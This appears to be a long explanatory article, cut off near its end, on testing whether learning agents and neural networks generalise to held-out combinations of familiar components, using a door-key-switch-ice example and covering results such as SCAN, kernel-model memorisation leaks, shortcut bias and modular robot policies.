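# Testing agents on combinations they were never trained on: continual learning and transfer to held-out configurations

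## What is a held-out combination test?

A held-out combination test measures how well an agent generalises. The experimenter builds environments that differ in several features, trains the agent in some of them, and then tests it in one where every feature is familiar from training but the combination is new. Good behaviour there suggests that the agent learned about the features separately and can combine them in a way it never practised. Researchers have run such tests on simulated agents, robots, language models and people.

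Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step, the *agent* receives an observation of its environment and picks an action, and the environment changes in response. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training changes that rule. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, such as 1 when a door opens and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Many researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that quick success counts for more. Training usually aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

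*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of the field measured an agent's return in the same environment where the agent had trained. Policies that scored very well on this measure often did badly after slight changes to a level.

*Continual learning* means learning from environments or tasks that arrive one after another. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a setting in which the learner must master each task in turn while keeping what it learned from earlier ones, without access to data from future tasks. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, instead define it as the setting in which "the best agents never stop learning".

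### A door, a key, a switch and some ice

Suppose an agent has to get through a locked door. The door opens with a key in some rooms and with a wall switch in others. The floor is either dry or icy, and the agent slides on ice, so it has to brake early to stop where it wants. The rooms vary in two *factors*, the opening device and the floor. Each factor has two possible values, called *components*.

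| | Dry floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Key** | training | training |
| **Switch** | training | test |

Switch/ice is the held-out combination. Key/ice and switch/dry are its *neighbouring environments* because each shares one component with it. Key/dry shares neither component but is useful as a baseline. Comparing it with key/ice isolates the effect of ice, and comparing it with switch/dry isolates the effect of the switch.

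To pass, the agent must have learned from switch/dry how to find and press a switch, and from key/ice how to stop on a slippery floor. It must also have learned to stop in a way that does not depend on a key being at the end of the slide. Training may not teach this, because every icy room in training contained a key. A policy that looks for a key whenever the floor is icy would lose no reward in training, but in switch/ice it would look for a key that is not there.

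*AnyGoal* (2026) makes the same point about world models, which are networks that predict what an action will do. If the training data come from a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a model can predict the outcome from the state alone and make no errors on those data. Such a model must make errors when tested on familiar states and actions in pairings the data never included, wherever the action affects the outcome.

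*Compositional generalisation* is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar components. The test is meant to show whether this behaviour comes from *recombination*, in which the agent reuses what it learned about each component and combines it in a new way. The agent can also behave correctly for other reasons. The test also relies on ice and the switch having no strong *interaction*, which is an effect of the two together that can't be predicted from their separate effects, such as the switch freezing solid.

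One appeal of the design is that it uses few training environments relative to the number of possible combinations. Ten factors with two components each make 1,024 environments, while one baseline room plus ten rooms that each change a single factor make 11. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) uses a numerical version of the door layout for models that generate data. Its training environments are centred on (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and its target is at (a, a). The paper gives a proof that, for its class of model, the number of training environments can grow only in proportion to the number of factors and still be enough to reach exponentially many new combinations.

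### The formal version

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A *contextual* Markov decision process adds a context, *c*, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the seed, ID or parameter vector that determines a level in a game. The context can change only between episodes. Transitions, rewards, starting states and observations can all depend on *c*, so fixing *c* fixes the whole environment. Only the set of actions is the same in every context.

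For the door, *c* is the pair (device, floor), and the two sets of contexts are:

C_train = {(key, dry), (key, ice), (switch, dry)}

C_test = {(switch, ice)}

R(π, C) is the expected return of policy π, averaged over the contexts in C. The goal is to maximise R(π, C_test) using experience from C_train alone. The test set can contain a single context, but Kirk and colleagues warn that an algorithm developed against only one test context may end up fitted to its peculiarities.

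The definition doesn't specify whether the agent can observe *c*. Some experimenters supply a *task descriptor*, an input that tells the agent which components make up the current environment. Without one, the agent has to infer the type of floor from how it looks or from the first time it slips.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state three conditions for a proper test of this kind. No combination may occur in both training and test, every component in the test must have occurred in training, and so must every rule for combining components. The condition about rules is easy to overlook. In the door rooms, the rule is roughly that the floor determines how to move and the device determines where to go, and it applies in all three training rooms.

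A common summary of the outcome is the *generalisation gap*, the average return in training environments minus the average return in test environments:

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Suppose an agent scores 1 for opening the door, and it does so in 96%, 90% and 96% of episodes in the three training rooms but only 60% in switch/ice. Its training average is 0.94, so the gap is 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34. A policy that picks actions at random and opens the door in 2% of episodes in every room has a gap of 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. By this measure, the random policy generalises perfectly, even though it never learned to open the door.

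The gap can also overstate a failure to generalise, because the test room may be harder. If a *reference agent*, one trained directly on switch/ice, opens the door in only 70% of episodes, then 0.24 of the 0.34 reflects the difficulty of the room, leaving only 0.10 to attribute to a failure to generalise. Kirk and colleagues think the gap can be useful when steady performance matters more than high performance, or for separating algorithms with nearly equal test scores. They advise looking at test performance first, which seems right for held-out combinations too.

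### New combinations, new samples and new components

"Generalisation" covers several quite different requirements. Kirk and colleagues illustrate them with a simulated world in which friction and gravity vary. In training, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges over the same values while friction stays at 1. The two never vary together, so the training set has the same L shape as the three door rooms.

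| Test | Friction and gravity | Door example |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of a familiar kind | friction 0.5, gravity 1 | key/dry with the furniture moved |
| New combination | friction 0.5, gravity 0.5 | switch/ice |
| New component | friction 0.2, gravity 0.5 | a keypad, or a floor of sand |

Kirk and colleagues call the middle row "combinatorial interpolation" and the bottom row "extrapolation". The word "interpolation" fits friction better than it fits keys and switches, which have no order or intermediate values.

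The top row is what many popular benchmarks measure. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the agent usually trains on 200 randomly generated levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. Each level is determined by a random seed with no visible structure, so an experimenter cannot use the seed to choose which components a level includes. A held-out combination test needs an environment whose factors the experimenter can set by hand.

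The choice of row makes a large difference, at least for image recognition. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets and graded the tests by how many components a test image had to share with the closest training image. No model generalised properly when the test involved unseen components, while nearly every model was perfect when the test combinations had all occurred in training. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared components.

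With three or more factors, what the test measures depends on how much of the combination is new. A network that has fused shape and size into a single feature can still recognise a small blue cube if it has seen small cubes in other colours, but it fails if it has never seen a small cube. With only two factors, as in the door example, the agent can't rely on a fused feature in this way, because the only pair is the one held out.

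### From systematicity to SCAN

The idea predates the experiments. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

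Their explanation is that the related sentences are made of the same parts, and that each part means approximately the same thing wherever it occurs. They infer that mental representations also have parts. On their account, neural networks learn by tracking how often things occur together. Such a network might happen to behave systematically, but nothing in its design would guarantee it.

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built SCAN, a small language of 13 words that yields 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" translates to JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent neural networks, which read and write sequences one item at a time, in 180 configurations, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

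| What the networks had to do in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carry out a random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Produce 24 to 48 actions after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combine "turn left" with other words after meeting the command only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combine "jump" with other words after meeting it only on its own | 1.2% |

The "jump" test has the same structure as the door example, with the verb in place of the opening device and the modifier in place of the floor. The network was trained on "run", "run twice" and "jump", then had to carry out "jump twice", and almost every attempt failed.

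In the "turn left" test, by contrast, the action was not held out of combinations. The network saw the command only in isolation, but commands such as "walk left" also required it to turn left, so it often produced that action in training. A test designer therefore has to check what the agent does in training as well as what it is told.

Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" test may be too hard for a machine to interpret, because it has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. So they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks did generalise, but gradually, whereas a learner that had grasped the rule would have needed no such examples.

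Researchers almost immediately disputed what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that the dataset does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, add that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas SCAN and its successors measure only behaviour. They also return to Hadley's 1994 distinction between *weak* systematicity, which covers new combinations of familiar words that each keep a grammatical position they have held before, and *strong* systematicity, which covers words in positions they have never held. The "jump" test is aimed at strong systematicity. The door example is less demanding in this respect, since the switch does the same job in the test as in training.

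SCAN scores have since risen, though not for all models. According to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a specialised model given a specification of the grammar reaches 99.6%, while transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained directly on SCAN still fail on longer sequences and new templates. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of the near-perfect methods rely on extra generated training data or drastic changes to the architecture. When Fu and Liu fine-tuned two small open language models from 2024, the models scored 12% to 23% on longer sequences and 69% to 79% on "turn left", depending on the model and the training method.

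The most recent evidence distinguishes recombining familiar rule components from learning rules that apply more widely, two abilities that are often both called "systematic". Lake and Baroni had later trained networks on a long series of small invented grammars to teach them to learn a new grammar from a few examples. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, rebuilt such a network and confirmed its high score, 95.2%. But they found that only one of the benchmark's 200 test grammars contained a form of rule that was absent from training. The network had little trouble with new pairings of familiar rule components. It failed on rules of unfamiliar form, and it could get a two-rule chain wrong even when it answered both halves correctly. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the challenge from 1988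 remains open. An agent may therefore do well on a held-out combination test by recombining familiar pieces, without having learned a rule that applies beyond them.

Other researchers extended the design from strings of words to agents that act. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, gave a simulated agent instructions such as "find a red ball". They split the colours into two groups and the shapes into two groups, which gave four sets of colour-shape combinations. They trained the agent on three sets and tested it on the fourth.

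### When the agent may learn, and in what order

In a *zero-shot test*, the agent gets no training in the held-out combination. Even an agent designed to learn continually must stop learning during the test. A policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within a single episode, which Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow. For example, an agent that slides past the switch can turn round and brake earlier on its next attempt. But it can't carry over what it learned to the next test episode.

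In an *adaptation test*, the agent does train in switch/ice, and the experimenter measures how fast it improves, ideally against an agent that starts from nothing. The two tests can give different results. An agent that fails its first ten attempts and then succeeds every time has a poor zero-shot score, but it may have learned far faster than a beginner would. Zero-shot performance matters most where early mistakes have serious consequences, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues concentrate on it.

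The other choice is whether to train the agent jointly or sequentially. In *joint training*, each new episode can put the agent in any of the three training rooms. In *sequential training*, the agent gets a long block of key/dry episodes, then a block of key/ice, then a block of switch/dry. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes joint training on many tasks as a timeless version of continual training.

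The training order affects how to interpret a failure. The agent last trained on ice in the second of the three blocks. If it now skids past the switch, it may be unable to recombine what it knows, or it may have forgotten how to brake. *Forgetting* is a loss of performance on an earlier environment caused by later training. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to put the agent back in key/ice and see whether it can still stop.

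## When does training determine what to do in the missing combination?

Suppose an agent has learned the three training rooms well. It needs 10 steps to open the door in key/dry, 14 in key/ice and 12 in switch/dry, so ice adds 4 steps and the switch adds 2. If both increases apply in switch/ice, it will need 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 steps there. But if it slides past the switch and has to turn back, it may need 25.

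The extra 9 steps are the interaction. The full sum, in which a term counts only where the room has that component, is:

steps = 10 + 2 (switch) + 4 (ice) + interaction (switch and ice together)

The last term does not affect any training room. Whether it is 0, 9 or −3, the agent needs 10, 14 and 12 steps in the training rooms, so more practice there would not reveal its value. An experimenter can look for an interaction by training a reference agent in switch/ice, though a poor score there can have other causes. The tested agent cannot train in switch/ice, so any prediction it makes about that room depends on an assumption about how floors and devices combine.

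### How many rooms are enough

A quantity is *additive* if each component has a fixed value and a combination's value is the sum of its components' values. With n devices and m floors, there are n + m values to find. One of them is redundant, because adding 1 to every device's value and subtracting 1 from every floor's value leaves all the totals unchanged. So n + m − 1 rooms can be enough to work out all n × m, which for the door is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

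The training rooms also have to be connected. Two rooms have a direct link if they share a component, and a chain of such links must join every training room to every other. The value of a missing room then follows from adding and subtracting along the chain:

switch/ice = switch/dry − key/dry + key/ice = 12 − 10 + 14 = 16

Without key/dry, the agent trains only in the two opposite rooms, key/ice and switch/dry. All four components still occur in training, but the two rooms have none in common. Their step counts add up to 26, so the counts for key/dry and switch/ice must also add up to 26, but training doesn't determine either count on its own. They could be 10 and 16, or 13 and 13. The agent never encounters ice without a key, so it can't separate their effects.

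A training set can have enough rooms without connecting them. With a keypad and a sandy floor added, the grid has nine rooms, of which five should be enough. An experimenter might pick the four rooms that combine key or switch with dry or icy floor, and add keypad/sand as the fifth. These rooms include all six components, but keypad/sand shares none with the other four, so training doesn't determine the step count for keypad/dry. Replacing switch/ice and keypad/sand with keypad/dry and key/sand connects the training rooms without increasing their number.

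The layout also affects how much measurement errors change the estimate for a missing room. If one baseline room shares a component with every other training room, as key/dry does in this last set, any missing room can be estimated from three measurements. In a staircase layout, where each room shares a component only with the rooms before and after it, estimating the most distant corner can take five. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the estimate is three times that of a single measurement in the first case and five times in the second.

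Training in more rooms than the minimum makes it possible to check for interactions. If an agent trains in six connected rooms of the nine, the step count in any room that is part of a closed loop can be predicted from the other five, and a mismatch reveals an interaction. The door grid has no training rooms beyond the minimum, so it doesn't allow this check. Even on a larger grid, a successful check covers only the rooms in the loop, and the missing room may still have an interaction.

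### No method wins in every world

Whether two effects interact can depend on the scale. Ice raised the step count from 10 to 14 in the rooms with a key, which is 4 more steps, or 1.4 times as many. If ice multiplies the step count, switch/ice takes 12 × 1.4 = 16.8 steps instead of 12 + 4 = 16. Both rules fit the three training rooms exactly.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call an interaction a "generative effect" in *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization*. They say a problem has none when changing either component has the same effect whatever the other component is, so the two changes can come in either order. Their example of a generative effect is multiplication. If the outcome is a × b, raising b by 1 adds a to the outcome, so the size of the change depends on a. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, since doubling b always doubles the outcome. They mention redefining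 the concepts as one way to remove a generative effect, and taking logarithms would do that here.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over every possible rule for combining components, no learning method recovers the correct rule more often than any other. The theorem assumes that the methods fit the training environments perfectly, choose among equally many candidate functions, and have the true function among their candidates. In the door example, for every world in which switch/ice takes 16 steps, there is another with the same three training rooms in which it takes 25, so a method that predicts 16 is right in the first world and wrong in the second.

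The average gives every conceivable rule the same weight, including one under which pressing a switch on ice takes a million steps. The rules for real floors and devices are not drawn at random from that set, so the theorem gives no reason to think that additivity is a bad guess about real rooms. The theorem does mean that a method's success on one set of environments is evidence of how well it suits those environments, and can't establish that it handles new combinations well in general. Fu and colleagues also prove that, without generative effects, some method can solve the problem if every component occurs in training and the training data are enough to identify each separate effect. The two opposite rooms include every component but don't identify the separate effects.

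### Why seeing every component is not enough

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, use the term *compositional support* for cases where every component in the test also occurs in training, which was one of Fu and Liu's conditions for a proper test. This condition is necessary almost by definition, since an agent that never encountered a keypad in training has learned nothing about keypads to recombine. But it can't be sufficient, because the two opposite rooms also have compositional support.

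Their experiments show two more ways it falls short. They trained networks to draw images of two simple shapes on a black background from a list of each shape's position, type, size and colour. In the main experiment, one shape stayed at or near a standard setting while the other varied, which gives the same L-shaped layout as the door rooms. One kind of network drew the whole image at once, and the other drew each shape separately, then laid one over the other by a fixed rule. The table gives R² over all combinations. A perfect drawing scores 1, always drawing the average image scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

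| Network | Training images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the whole image at once | random sample of all combinations | 0.931 |
| Draws the whole image at once | L-shaped layout | −0.500 |
| Draws the shapes separately | L-shaped layout | 0.951 |
| Draws the shapes separately | L-shaped layout with some positions missing | 0.895 |
| Draws the shapes separately | both shapes always in similar settings | 0.589 |

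The first row shows that the whole-image network could draw such pictures. With the L-shaped layout, it still scored 0.948 on combinations like those in training but failed on the rest. The network that drew shapes separately trained on the same images and succeeded, so the outcome here depended on the learner's structure as well as the data.

In the fourth row, some positions never occurred, and the network failed at exactly those positions. The last row is more surprising because every component did occur. But the two shapes were always so close together that the front one hid part of the one behind, and the network never saw that part. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a condition called *sufficient support*, which requires every part of a component to affect the output somewhere in the training combinations. Similarly, an agent that always wears spiked boots in key/ice often walks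 on icy floors but learns nothing about slipping.

If the training data provides both kinds of support, a model that has the right rule for combining components and fits the data perfectly is provably correct on every new combination. The proof also requires some smoothness and one starting point where the model's parts are already correct. The most important assumption is that the model has the rule from the start. For overlapping shapes, a programmer can write the rule down. In the door rooms, the rule includes what happens when a sliding agent reaches a switch, which the training rooms don't determine. Not all of these conditions are necessary. A version of the network that drew partly transparent shapes scored 0.979, even though no training set could meet the sufficient-support condition for it.

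### What a learner assumes by default

Most learning systems have no built-in rule for combining devices and floors. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) works out what one large class of them, called *kernel models*, does instead. A kernel model computes a fixed set of features from its input and outputs a weighted sum of them, learning only the weights. Many weightings may fit the training data, and the usual training methods find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. Very wide neural networks, and networks that start with large weights, behave approximately like kernel models.

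The theory covers inputs whose similarity depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard this as the best case for recombination, since no other similarities can influence the model.

Their theorem is that the output for any input is a sum of values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. With two factors, the output in a training room is

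f(device, floor) = value(device) + value(floor) + value(device and floor together)

up to a constant. The last term allows the model to fit any training data at all, including a room that takes 25 steps. In a room it has never met, that term drops out, and only the values of the device and the floor remain. A kernel model is therefore additive exactly where it has no data, although nobody told it to be. It can't predict 25 steps for switch/ice except by getting the values of ice or the switch wrong.

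With three factors, the model can also use the values of familiar pairs. For example, a room might have a lamp and two signs, one above the other. Each sign shows one of six symbols, three of which mean "left" and three "right". When the lamp is green the upper sign counts, and when it is red the lower one does. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this kind of task *context dependence*. Suppose some pairs of symbols never occur together in training, but every symbol occurs with both lamp colours. The model can then assign −1 (left) or +1 (right) to each pairing of green with an upper symbol or red with a lower symbol, and 0 to all other pairings. The sum of these values gives the correct direction for any pair of symbols, familiar or not.

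The additive model works only if each symbol has appeared under each lamp in training. If a blue lamp meant the same as the green one, and a symbol had appeared only under green, no sum of learned values would give the answer under blue. The model would have to treat the two lamps as equivalent, which an additive model can't do.

*Transitive equivalence* is impossible for a similar reason. The learner has to judge whether two items belong to the same hidden group, and to infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. Let A and B be in one group, and D and E in the other. The output should be positive for the pairs (A, B) and (D, E) and negative for (A, E) and (D, B). If all four pairs are new, each output is a value for the first item plus a value for the second. The outputs for the two matching pairs then add up to

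first(A) + second(B) + first(D) + second(E)

and so do the outputs for the two mismatched pairs. The same total would have to be both positive and negative. By contrast, a model can learn to judge which of two items ranks higher, because it can give each item a rank and subtract one from the other. The two tasks look alike, but only the ranking task is additive.

This limit applies to learners whose features stay fixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained small networks with tiny initial weights, which forces the networks to develop their own features. These networks did solve transitive equivalence. Individual units developed identical weights for equivalent items, so what the network learned about A and B carried over to C. An image network trained on pairs of handwritten digits generalised partially when the digits were far enough apart and not at all when they overlapped. But on tasks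 that additive values can solve, the deep image networks in the study mostly behaved additively, although their design did not require it.

### The memorisation leak

A kernel model can get the missing combination wrong even when the right answer is just the sum of its components' values. In a two-by-two grid with cells 11, 12, 21 and 22, the first digit gives the component of factor A and the second gives the component of factor B. For each factor, component 1 is worth −1 and component 2 is worth 1. The training targets for 11, 12 and 21 are then −2, 0 and 0, and the right answer for the missing cell, 22, is 2.

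If the model has only one feature per component, the minimum-norm solution gives each component its true value and predicts 2. Now add one feature per combination, as strong as the others. The model still fits the training data perfectly, but with different weights:

| Feature | Components only | Components and combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A, first component | −1 | −4/7 |
| B, first component | −1 | −4/7 |
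| A, second component | 1 | 2/7 |
| B, second component | 1 | 2/7 |
| Combination 11 | none | −6/7 |
| Combination 12 | none | 2/7 |
| Combination 21 | none | 2/7 |
| Combination 22 | none | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 12/7 |
| **Prediction for 22** | **2** | **4/7** |

For cell 11, the weights in the right-hand column give −4/7 − 4/7 − 6/7 = −2, which is the target. The two component features could have produced this target alone, but spreading it over three features gives a smaller sum of squared weights, which is what the minimum-norm solution minimises. Part of what the model should have learned about the components therefore ends up in features that each apply to only one training cell. Those features are absent in cell 22, so the prediction there falls to less than a third of the right answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*.

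They derive the size of the leak for larger grids in which the values of the components average zero. The model trains on every combination that includes at least one of p chosen components of either factor. All its predictions for new combinations then shrink by the same proportion:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the features represent a single component, and has a maximum of 1/2 when there are no combination features. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model predicts 4 when the right answer is 6. With p = 4, it predicts about 5.3. More training combinations therefore reduce the error, but the formula doesn't depend on the number of examples of each combination. In random networks of the most common type, S eventually approaches zero as depth increases, and the network becomes just a look-up table of its training data.

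Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the formula on image networks that had to add two numbers, each shown as a picture. As the formula predicted, the networks' answers for new pairs were too close to zero and roughly proportional to the right answers. They improved when training included more combinations and when the two pictures were further apart, which made it easier for the network to represent them separately. But the exact amounts didn't match the formula, and the networks' features changed considerably during training, which the theory doesn't allow for. The leak seems to occur in deep networks, but experimenters can't yet use the theory to predict its size.

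### Shortcut bias

A leak weakens a correct rule. A learner can also pick up the wrong rule if the choice of training combinations makes that rule work most of the time.

Suppose that training in the lamp-and-signs task leaves out every room in which the upper sign means "right" and the lower one means "left". Under the green lamp, where the upper sign counts, "left" is correct for 18 of the 27 remaining pairs of symbols. Under the red lamp, where the lower sign counts, "right" is correct for 18 of the 27. The rule "green means left, red means right" ignores the signs but is correct in two thirds of the training rooms, and the model can memorise the other third. The rule is wrong in every test room. The upper sign there always means "right" and the lower one "left", so the correct answer is "right" under green and "left" under red.

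Because of this *shortcut bias*, the kernel models in Lippl and Stachenfeld's study answered either all or none of the test cases correctly, depending on how strongly their features represented single components and pairs. When the experimenters left out fewer pairs of symbols, so that the lamp alone predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, a much wider range of models succeeded. Deep image networks followed the same pattern, scoring better than chance with the smaller gaps and worse than chance with the largest. A network that had learned nothing would score at chance, so the networks that scored below chance had learned something that worked in training but led to wrong answers in the test.

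An agent that looks for a key whenever the floor is icy has learned a shortcut of the same kind. If it also goes to the switch on every dry floor, its rule is right in two of the three training rooms, and it can memorise key/dry as an exception. Lippl and Stachenfeld also analyse this layout, which they call "partial exposure". When component and combination features are equally strong, a kernel model still prefers the correct answer in the missing cell, but with only 2/7 of its training margin. Anything else that favours the key, such as a longer training block in key/ice, can overcome this smaller margin more easily.

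### More images or more combinations?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether enough data would make these problems disappear. They trained image networks to name two properties of a picture, such as shape and colour. In the basic set-up, each property had three values and each value occurred in two training combinations, so training covered six of the nine cells. The six were all connected, and five would be enough to determine an additive quantity.

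The networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but on unseen ones accuracy dropped by 27% to 95%, depending on the dataset. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property dropped by only 3% to 17%, while accuracy on the other fell much more. For example, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in new colours. Uselis and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations, which experimenters normally must not do, so these figures tend to understate the drops.

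They then gave the networks up to four times as many images of the same combinations, but drops of 60% to 80% remained. In that experiment, though, each value occurred in only one combination. If every red thing is a square and every square is red, a network can't learn which of the two labels goes with the colour, however many red squares it sees. This is the same problem as with the two opposite rooms, so the failure is little evidence about the value of data in general. A follow-up with photographs of real objects is more convincing, because each value occurred in two combinations. More images of the same combinations brought no improvement there either.

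With 60,000 coloured digits in each case, a standard network's accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66% after training on 40% of the combinations to 95% after training on 80%. At moderate coverage, a simple classifier could read off both properties from the network's features, but the features of a new combination were not positioned where the network's own classifier would label them correctly. The representation became close to *linear* only when training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations. In a linear representation, the features of a red square are roughly the sum of the features of "red" and the features of "square".

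Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are linear, two combinations per value are enough. Their proof adapts the chain argument, replacing step counts with lists of numbers. For n shapes and n colours, it uses the combinations (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and so on, closing the loop at (n, 1). These form 2n connected cells, one more than the minimum. Solving the equations gives the features of every combination, provided that no value's features are a mixture of the others'. The argument needs the loop because two combinations per value do not guarantee that the cells are connected. With four shapes and four colours, two separate two-by-two blocks would also give each value two combinations, but nothing would relate the features in one block to those in the other.

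The proof shows that two combinations per value are enough for a network that already has linear representations, but in the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed such representations only after training on most of the grid. Prior training on other images may reduce the number of combinations needed. CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained vision models, identified some properties in new combinations with more than 90% accuracy when the experimenters assumed linearity and used two combinations per value, but they did much worse on other properties.

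### From predictions to policies

These results all concern systems that predict a number, a label or an image. The theory carries over only in part to policies, which choose sequences of actions.

A policy needs to rank actions correctly but doesn't need their exact values, so a leak that shrinks all the values by the same proportion does no harm. The agent can choose wrongly, however, when it compares a recombined option with a familiar one. For example, an agent that correctly values a familiar route at 1, but values a new route at 4/7 when it is really worth 2, will choose the worse route.

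Two factors can also interact in their effect on the number of steps without interacting in their effect on the right behaviour. If the ice near the switch is so slippery that every approach takes at least 25 steps, the best plan may still be the one the agent could learn from the training rooms, which is to brake early and press the switch. The agent would then behave correctly even though nobody could have predicted how long it would take. In other rooms the best plan changes. For example, sliding into the far wall and walking back might be quicker than braking, and the agent would not have learned that in any training room.

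Policies are fragile because they choose a sequence of actions, whereas an image classifier makes one judgement per image. In a room where any mistake is final, an agent that picks the right action 95% of the time has a probability of 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, of getting through 16 steps. Mistakes can also take the agent to places that have no counterpart in training, such as the stretch of ice beyond the switch. But most mistakes are not final. Unlike a classifier, the agent can correct them, for example by turning back when it sees that it has slid too far.

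A recent result about language models comes closer to a theory of recombination for policies. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a written chain of reasoning as a series of choices between reusable modules. Some modules are skills, and others determine which earlier result goes into the next step. The paper proves that familiar modules fit together in a new problem if, for every point where the problem connects modules, training has included a compatible connection. This condition is stricter than compositional support, which only requires each part to occur somewhere in training. An agent in switch/ice could meet it if braking always ended with the agent standing still in front of the device, and pressing a switch always started from that same situation. The condition would fail if pressing the switch depended on how the agent arrived.

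The experiments used 24 fixed functions that transform a string. A language model first learned from worked examples that chained three functions. It then had 300 rounds of reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct final string, and was tested on chains of four functions that it had never seen.

| Training after the worked examples | Accuracy on new four-function chains |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
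| Reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on three-function chains | 42.6% |

Practice on the separate parts helped far less than practice on combinations of them. The test chains were longer than any in training, so their length may explain part of the difficulty. A second experiment tested chains no longer than those in training. After training on chains of two and three functions, with every function included in the worked examples, the model solved 98% of familiar three-function chains and 55% of new ones. When the worked examples left out four of the functions, accuracy on new three-function chains was 36%, even though reinforcement learning included every function.

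The string task has no interactions like those that cause problems for the door agent. Each function does the same thing to any string it receives, so knowing the functions is enough to work out the answer to every new chain. The model solved barely half of the new chains even in the better condition. Its failures can't be due to missing information about the combination, whereas an agent that fails in switch/ice may lack that information.

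## Which combinations should be trained on, and which held out?

In the door grid, training needs three of the four rooms to connect all the components, so only one is left for the test. But a grid of 20 mazes and 20 tasks has 400 combinations, or *cells*, and 39 connected cells would be enough to determine an additive quantity. The experimenter still has to decide how many more cells to train on, which ones, and how many of the rest to test.

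### Robots, mazes and tasks

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, used a grid of simulated robot arms and tasks. They split each policy into two networks. A task module received the scene and passed a short list of numbers to a robot module, which also received the arm's joint angles and set the forces at the joints:

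action = robot module(task module(scene), joint angles)

Policies for the same task shared a task module, and policies for the same arm shared a robot module. To run an arm on a task it had never practised, the researchers connected the arm's robot module to the task's module. This can fail if a robot module learns a separate response to each task module it trains with, so they limited how much information could pass between the two.

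In one experiment, three robot arms had to reach for blocks of four colours. Devin and colleagues trained 11 of the 12 arm-colour combinations together and held out the four-link arm reaching for the black block. In another, three arms had to reach a point, push a block or insert a peg, and the held-out combination was the four-link arm pushing the block. The table gives the final distance from the target, averaged over four test positions.

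| Policy for the four-link arm | Reach the black block | Push the block |
|---|---|---|
| Matching task module | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Wrong task module | 2.04 | 1.17 |
| Random network | 1.27 | 1.31 |

In the wrong-module baseline, which used the module for another colour, the arm finished further from the black block than it did with a random network. An arm that reached for any block would sometimes have ended up near the black one even with the wrong module, so the matching module must have supplied the information about colour.

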